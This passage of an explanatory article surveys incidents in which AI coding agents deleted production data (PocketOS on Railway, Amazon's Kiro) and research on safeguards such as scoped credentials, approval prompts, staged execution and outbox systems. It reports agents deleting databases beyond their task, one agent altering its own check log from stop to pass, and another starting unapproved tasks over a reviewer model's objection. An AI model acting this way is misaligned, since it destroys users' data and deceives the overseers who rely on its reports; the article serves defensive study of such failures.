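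Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In his post, Crane treats the reply as a confession, but a language model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of the cause, because the model writes it afterwards from the same conversation. The facts about the token and the request are better supported, because Railway confirms them.

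The post went up about 30 hours after the deletion. At that point, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, reports that PocketOS got all of it back, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data for disaster recovery, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

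Abdelwahab also said that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the website, but deletions through the API, like this one, were immediate and final. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API. It also now delays deleting a volume's backups, which the old API request deleted along with the volume, or at least made appear unavailable.

The gap was publicly known. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume lost on April 13. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website.

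Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens existed. Crane wrote that every token had full powers and that customers had spent years asking for narrower ones. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens made the broadest type the easiest to pick. Either way, Crane's token had far more power than its task needed.

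### What happened with Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, had an outage in a region in mainland China. The following February the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A Terraform plan would mark that as a replacement, but neither the newspaper's account nor AWS's mentions a list of changes that someone could have read beforehand.

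Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or with a manual change. It called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted. It also said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

The two explanations of the cause are compatible. According to the Financial Times' sources, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers in these cases didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The engineer's role made the deletion possible, but Kiro reportedly chose to do it, which Amazon's statement doesn't dispute. Amazon is right that any tool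 with that role could have caused the outage, but a person with the same role might not have decided to delete the environment.

Amazon and the Financial Times differ more sharply over a second incident. Employees told the newspaper about an earlier outage involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that the cause was user error "in both instances" and that the other incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then said in its own statement that the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. Both statements can be true if the incident stayed inside the company, but Amazon hasn't described it.

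Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production and by training staff. Peer review has a second person check the change, but the reviewer still needs a readable account of it. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures.

### Safeguards that work when nobody reads the plan

The data at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS survived only because the hosting companies had copies their customers didn't know about. Teams can set up their own protections that work even if an approver is careless or absent.

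Deletion protection is a cloud setting that blocks deletion of an object until someone turns the setting off. After the incident, Grigorev switched it on for his database and also added Terraform's `prevent_destroy`. In February, `prevent_destroy` on the database would have stopped Terraform from planning the destroy at all, and the whole platform would have stayed up. With only AWS's deletion protection, Terraform would have deleted other parts of the platform and failed at the database, so the site would have gone down but the data would have survived. Unlike `prevent_destroy`, AWS's setting also blocks deletions that don't go through Terraform, such as Claude's one-by-one cleanup.

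Grigorev notes that anyone can remove either protection with an explicit command. These protections prevent accidents, but an agent with permission to change the database's settings could switch off AWS's protection as a step towards some other goal. To prevent this, a team has to withhold that permission from the agent.

Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a deletion, though it doesn't prevent one. That's plenty for a busy booking system, whose failure Crane noticed within minutes, but it may be too short for data that nobody uses at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks for the data until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed.

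AWS's nightly backups weren't independent, meaning they didn't survive the deletion of the original database, and Grigorev didn't know that until he needed one. A nightly job now exports the database to files in S3, AWS's file storage, which Terraform doesn't manage. Any work submitted after the last export can still be lost. If the last backup was made at 2 AM and the database is deleted at 11 PM, 21 hours of homework are lost.

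He also tests that his backups can be restored. Every night an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database to save money and deletes the previous night's copy. (The job therefore deletes a full copy of production every night without asking anyone, which is one more reason to have deletion protection on the real one.)

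Separate accounts limit the damage a mistake can do. If the new website had had its own AWS account, and the laptop had held credentials only for that account, `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file would have looked for the production database in an account that didn't contain it. Grigorev said he would use separate accounts if he had a team for each service, but he works alone and thinks the extra effort isn't worth it. He chose a separate Terraform project in the same account instead.

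PocketOS shows how such a boundary can fail. Its agent was working in staging but could reach a token that covered everything. A separate environment protects production only if the agent can't find a credential that works in both.

The safeguard closest to plan-and-apply is to give planning and applying to different identities. An identity here is the login or role under which a program sends its requests. With Terraform, the work can go like this:

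1. The agent edits the configuration and runs `terraform plan` with credentials that can read but not change anything.
2. It opens a pull request with the edit.
3. A pipeline, which holds the credentials for making changes, saves a plan and waits.
4. A person confirms, and the pipeline applies that saved plan.

If the agent tries to apply the change itself in step 1, the cloud rejects the request. Under this arrangement, Claude could still have told Grigorev about the hundred resources, but it couldn't have created any. The person in step 4 may still approve without reading, so this works best with deletion protection and backups. The read credentials are also a weak point, because Terraform's state often contains passwords.

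Telling an agent what not to do is a weaker safeguard. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings and Cursor has its own instructions for the model, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are advice and that the systems that receive the agent's requests have to do the enforcing. Grigorev reached a similar view about blocking individual commands, and said an agent shouldn't have access to the production database.

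Some developers are removing dangerous operations from their tools altogether. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of the database toolkit Prisma has no reset command and drops the "shadow" database that earlier versions needed. This helps only with deletions made through Prisma, because an agent with the database's password can still send SQL directly to the database.

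### What tools for agents allow by default

HashiCorp now offers a server that lets AI models work with Terraform through MCP, the standard Neon's server also uses. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference*, an agent without an HCP Terraform token can only look up public documentation. With a token, it can inspect workspaces and start runs that either only plan, or plan and then apply "if approved".

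The operations that HashiCorp classes as destructive are off unless whoever runs the server sets `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS` to true:

- starting a run that approves itself
- starting a run that destroys a workspace's infrastructure
- applying a run that is waiting for approval, or discarding or cancelling a run
- deleting a workspace, a project or a team
- forcing open a workspace that is stuck in a lock

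By default, the agent can propose a change, but a person has to confirm it in HCP Terraform. Mikhalev (2026) tried the version that came out of testing in June 2026 and confirms in *Terraform MCP server GA* that the run waits for a person.

The switch covers the whole server, so a team that wants it on for a test workspace and off for production has to run two servers with different tokens. Even with the switch off, an agent with a suitable token can change a workspace's settings (which HashiCorp labels potentially destructive), edit variables, or give a team access to a project. HashiCorp's reference doesn't cover workspaces that apply every plan automatically, so a team should check that setting before relying on the approval.

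Mikhalev worries most that if someone turns on the switch and an agent applies a change, an auditor may later find no record of who approved it. He suggests a policy that blocks any apply in a workspace without the tag "approver-recorded". But a tag belongs to the workspace, not to a particular run, so it can't show who approved each change. The server also lets agents create tags when the switch is off, so a team that adopted this policy would have to disable the tool that creates tags.

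Pulumi, a competitor of Terraform, has an agent of its own called Neo. Its commands `pulumi preview` and `pulumi up` correspond to plan and apply. Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model* describes three modes that determine when Neo stops to ask:

| Mode | Before a preview | Before a deployment | Before opening a pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Balanced | Goes ahead | Asks | Goes ahead |
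| Auto | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

An administrator sets the organization's default mode, and each user can pick a different one for a task. The approver is normally the person who started the task, so a team that wants a second reviewer has to use the pull request. Neo also has an optional Plan Mode, in which it researches the job and agrees on an approach with the user before acting. The resulting plan describes the intended work and is not a forecast like the one from `pulumi preview`.

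Neo acts as the user, with all of that user's permissions. When the user starts it from the command line, it also inherits the logins and settings on their computer. A newer feature lets a task use a single, narrower role instead, but Pulumi is still rolling it out to customers on its two higher-priced plans.

Neo also has a read-only mode. Pulumi promoted it by telling users that they can let Neo run alone and trust that the output will be a pull request. According to the documentation, however, the mode blocks changes in Pulumi's own service, but Neo may still be able to open stored credentials for a customer's AWS or Google account, and only an instruction to the model tells it not to change anything there. Pulumi advises customers to set firm limits through permissions, partly because Neo doesn't ask before reading things, a choice the company made so that people wouldn't tire of the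 prompts.

Scheduled tasks may run when nobody is around to answer. Neo gives them automatic approval and read-only permission unless the user or the organization has chosen otherwise.

Railway has an agent too, and Abdelwahab writes that it holds all destructive operations for the user's review. Two customers have reported otherwise on the company's forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo writes that the agent was asked to look into a connection error, and that it deleted the database and its disk and set up empty ones. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) describes a similar swap, with 433 mebibytes of data on the missing volume. Nobody has verified either report, and a customer could have approved a staged change without understanding that it would replace the disk.

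Microsoft's operations agent for Azure has a Review mode, where a person approves or denies each proposed action, and an Autonomous mode, where the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the mode as separate from the agent's permissions, and the agent can change something in Azure only if both allow it. The system itself enforces approval for operations on Azure's infrastructure, but Microsoft treats the agent's other actions differently.

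## Can agent actions that have no plan be previewed?

Pulumi's agent can show a preview before a deployment because Pulumi already has a program that computes one. Most coding agents work in a shell, a text interface for running commands, and most shell commands have no such program. The effects of a script such as `./release.sh` are as hard to predict as those of a script that a Terraform provisioner runs.

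Agent developers use three substitutes for the plan. The agent can describe what it intends to do, its software can show a person each command before running it, or the software can run the command where it does no lasting harm and show the result.

### Plans that the agent writes

Many coding agents have a "plan mode" similar to Neo's. The user describes a task, and the agent reads files and searches the project without editing anything. The model then writes a plan in ordinary language, typically a list of steps and the files it expects to change. If the user approves, the agent's software lifts the restriction and the model starts work, with the plan as part of the text it reads. For the online shop, a plan might look like this:

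```
1. Add a "gift wrap" option to the checkout form.
2. Store the choice in the orders table.
3. Update the tests and run them.
```

This plan is useful to the user, who may know that another team is about to replace the checkout form. But like Neo's plans, it is not a forecast. For example, the user can't tell from step 2 whether the migration will lock the table. No program checks the agent's later commands against the three steps. Such a program would be hard to write because it would have to decide whether a given command belongs to "update the tests".

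*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely agents follow a plan. It covers 21,120 attempts by four models, run in a program called SWE-agent, to fix bugs from two public test sets. SWE-agent's standing instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. In other runs, the researchers removed this plan, left out a step, added one, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five actions.

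They scored each attempt like this:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of the planned steps that the agent took at all. Order is the share that it took in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent also took kinds of steps that weren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result has taken two of the four planned steps, in the right order and with nothing extra. It gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is 0.63.

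The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small took nearly all the steps in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially when the bug was easy. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but left steps out or changed their order. Adding a closing summary to the plan barely changed these three models' compliance, and their average scores in that variant ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.68 on the bugs it fixed and 0.44 on the others.

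The models sometimes followed habits from training instead of the plan. Devstral-small wrote the test before the fix even when the plan put it after, and both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote a test when the plan didn't include one.

Every model fixed fewer bugs without a plan, and repeating the plan every five actions raised the number fixed. But without a plan, each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it failed to fix with one, and 4 to 16 of these held up in repeated runs. In those cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then keep changing its fix to pass that test. A program that held an agent strictly to its plan would therefore block some good work.

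The researchers wrote these plans themselves, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The score also counts only the kinds of steps, so an agent could score a perfect 1 while editing a file nobody expected it to touch.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a stricter arrangement for Claude Code, closer to what an infrastructure reviewer would want. The user approves each document in turn, and the last is a task list that names the files each task may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared. This resembles Terraform's comparison of the result with the plan, except that the model runs the check and judges the outcome itself.

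The logs cover nine pieces of work and 247 checks. The agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 checks and stopped because of them in four. Most were harmless. Six came from a program that synchronized the folder with cloud storage, and three from changes the authors had requested or authorized midway. But in one case the agent recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the agent carried on.

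In the same project, the agent took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A second model, acting as reviewer, objected that nobody had approved them. The agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking the authors, who later had the result reversed.

Abdo and Brom studied their own work, had no comparison group, and used Claude Code for the analysis, so their counts are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. They suggest having ordinary software run the check and enforce the stop, but haven't tested this.

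Written limits still affect what agents do. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Qu and others in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never went beyond the request if the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. A plan can therefore make overreach less likely, but the user can't rely on it the way she can on a saved Terraform plan.

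### Approving a command by its text

An approval prompt is more specific than a written plan because it shows the exact command the agent would run. The command's effect can still depend on files that the prompt doesn't show.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, the "clean" rule deletes the folder `build/`, which `make` can rebuild. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which contain the source code and its history. The request, command and prompt are the same in both projects.

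In this case, running make with its `-n` option first would print the deletion command. Most programs have no such option, so the agent's software can't rely on one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwritten files made up 44% of the harm, deleted files 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In reports that mentioned whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent.

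In 31 of the 290 reports, one cause was a prompt that didn't tell the user what the command would do. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. People mostly report things that go badly wrong, so these figures can't show how often agents cause damage.

Approving a command can also permit more than the user has read. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex wrapped the edit in a longer script, and the approval prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chooses that option lets the agent edit any file this way without asking. Remembering approval for the whole script would be safer but nearly useless, since the agent is unlikely to write the same script twice.

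### What many small approvals cost

If an agent runs 200 commands in a session and the user spends ten seconds on each prompt, she spends 33 minutes reading prompts, and the agent sits idle whenever she is away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this usually leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the share at 97%.

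The high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the commands. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Showing people commands they ought to refuse would give better evidence.

Anthropic ran such a test, according to a post by Hyrax. People caught the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These are second-hand figures from a company that was promoting an automatic alternative, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

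Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code writes, and concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through single prompts. The gap in rejection rates is large enough to suggest something like that, but users may reject a plan simply to ask for a revision, and a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command.

Small approvals have another problem, which more careful reading wouldn't fix. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a password for another service, summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. All four steps are reasonable, but if the password ends up in the summary, the last step publishes it. Someone who approves the steps one by one never sees them together, whereas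 a Terraform plan lists all its changes at once.

Anthropic's alternative to constant prompts is auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's shell commands. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output. In the test Hyrax describes, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It doesn't get tired, but like a person reading a prompt, it can't tell what a command will do if that depends on the contents of a file. Running the command could give either reviewer that information.

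### Holding file changes until the end

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system named after "YOLO mode", a common term for letting an agent run without permission prompts. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the changed version. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of everything the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

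YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If the agent sees damage, it can return to the earlier snapshot and try something else.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, such as a private login key. The prompt names the file and the operation rather than the command, and the user can apply her answer to that file whichever command tries to read it.

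The researchers gave Claude Code 11 ordinary requests, such as checking or building a small project, that each led to a command with damaging side effects. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight.

In the remaining three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One command copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and Claude took the deletion to be a normal part of deployment. The original was still safe because YoloFS was holding the deletion for the user to review, but she would have had to recognize the mistake after Claude had explained it as normal. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short.

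On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It had to stop and wait for the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, not counting the final review. After a session of several hundred commands, the list of changes could be as hard to read as the plan with 400 labels.

### Running the command before approving it

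Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, reviews each command separately, after the command has run. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Caper handles each command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
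4. A separate model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The recording of a typical command was 62.5 kilobytes long, and the report was 0.9 kilobytes. NSync's shorter report served much the same purpose for an agent that struggled with the full Terraform plan.

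In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the migration command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes but not which tables had been deleted, so the approving model had to infer what the change in size meant. It blocked the command because data had been lost without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

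The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER consists of 682 programming requests that an agent can easily fulfil in a harmful way, for example by exposing a password. The researchers built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, by extending the tasks from the YoloFS study. It has 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
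|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A rule-based checker and three models trained to judge safety did no better than 15.0% on SABER and 62.7% on YoloFS-Ext, where lower is better. The best results among all the existing systems were 14.8% and 35.3%.

Caper prevented some of the harm but left more work unfinished. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any approval, because it declined or paused more often with Caper. Each system ran each task only once, so small differences are unreliable. YoloFS appears to have done slightly worse on SABER than running without approval, but the gap is about ten tasks out of 682.

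The YoloFS figures also leave out its last safeguard, a person's review before changes are committed. No users took part, so damage that the agent failed to undo counted as harm, although a person might have rejected it. The comparison is still informative about agents that review their own work. With YoloFS, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

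### Predicted and observed effects

Terraform's plans are forecasts, so a natural question is whether a forecast would have served Caper as well as a trial run. Wu and colleagues had the approving model predict each command's effects from the command and the files it refers to, and compared the results on YoloFS-Ext:

| What the approving model had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
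|---|---|---|
| Request, conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observation. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks. But the model blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins when it was given predictions, the same number as without them, and only one when it was given observed effects. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approving model uncertain, so it blocks to be safe.

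A reviewer can act on a Terraform provider's forecast because Terraform normally reports an error if the result doesn't match it. No similar check applies when a language model guesses what a shell command will do. If a system wrongly blocked six commands in ten, users would soon switch it off or override it by habit.

Observed effects help only if the approver understands them. With a weaker approving model, the report cut the share of twins that were blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. That model seems to have been cautious when it had little information, then found the changes acceptable once the report listed them.

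Giving an approver the user's goal may also make it more likely to accept damage. When the main approving model received only the command and its observed effects, harm was 1.0% and it blocked no twins. When it also received the request and the conversation, harm rose to 7.8%. The difference is only seven tasks, but it resembles Claude's acceptance of a deleted source folder as part of a deployment. The approver still needs the request, though, because deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for it.

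Running a quick command first adds little delay. Caper's median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command. But the approver of a 17-minute migration would have to wait 17 minutes for the report.

Snapshots can also be slow. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, copied a 250-megabyte project before each risky command, which lengthened a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. That is 39% longer, although the paper gives the overhead as 14.5%. Yan's system restores the copy only if the command reports an error, so it would not undo a command that successfully deleted the wrong files.

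### Messages and network calls

A snapshot can restore files but, as Yan points out, it can't take back a request already sent over the network. If an agent rents a server from AWS and a later step fails, restoring the project folder leaves the server running and costing money. Yan proposes that the system should have a defined reverse for every request it permits, such as shutting down the server. That works for a new server but not for a deleted database.

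Caper runs commands with the network off and reports each attempted connection and its destination, but the agent doesn't get the reply it may need to continue. For real use, Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer.

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, holds outgoing actions until the end of the task. It keeps file changes in a temporary copy and puts messages and calls to outside services in an outbox. For each item in the outbox, it records the destination, the content, and the earlier results the agent used to produce it. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole task against rules, one of which forbids sending information derived from a secret to an unauthorized destination. In the outage example, Cordon would trace the chat message back through the summary to the log that contained the password, and hold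 the message.

The researchers ran 45 workflows designed to end in some harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action every time. The researchers' own versions of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand and detected five more afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. This shows that the mechanism works on the cases it was built for, but the same rules defined both what Cordon enforces and what counted as a violation, so workflows written by someone else would be a harder test.

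An outbox works well for a chat message, because the agent can continue without an answer, but less well for a request for a new server, whose address the agent may need for its next step. Terraform would mark the address as "known after apply" and continue, but an agent that chooses each step based on the last result can't easily do that. Cordon can let commands reach a list of permitted sites while it records the traffic, but those requests go out before the final check.

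Cordon also needs a description of what each tool reads, changes and sends. It rejects tools whose effects can't be described, or records them as violations, much as Kubernetes refuses a dry run that would call a webhook with undeclared side effects. Both protections depend on accurate descriptions.

### What the approval covers

The substitutes differ in who works out the preview and in how much of the later action it controls:

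| | Who or what produces the preview | What the approver sees | What approval fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved Terraform plan | Terraform and the provider | Changes to each object | The actions and the known values |
| Agent's written plan | The agent's model | Intended steps | Nothing |
| Approval prompt | The agent's model, which writes the command | The command | At most the command's text |
| Staged execution | The software that ran the command | Changes the command made | Those changes |

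Staged execution links approval to the result most closely. Caper runs an allowed command only once and keeps the result, so the final changes are the ones that were approved. Neon runs a migration's SQL again after approval, so the second run can produce different changes.

A staged change can still go stale during a long session if the user edits the same file, and installing the staged copy would then overwrite her edit unless the system checks for it. Cordon lists the staged changes when a task is ready to commit, and promotes them only if they still match the list. It also limits each human approval to one item, one action, one destination and a limited time, which rules out open-ended permissions like the one for `sed -i`.

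With approval prompts, even the text of the command that runs can differ from what a person approved. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Wang that describes six ways an agent's software can run something other than what was approved. They also cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology company that had begun requiring approval from someone other than a change's author. Of the 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

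None of the substitutes would have given PocketOS a proper preview of the volume's deletion. A plan written at the start wouldn't have listed the deletion, because the agent decided on it halfway through the task. Caper would have reported an attempted connection to Railway, and Cordon's outbox could have held the request until someone approved it. But the approvers in both tools, like someone reading an approval prompt, would have seen only the volume's identifier.
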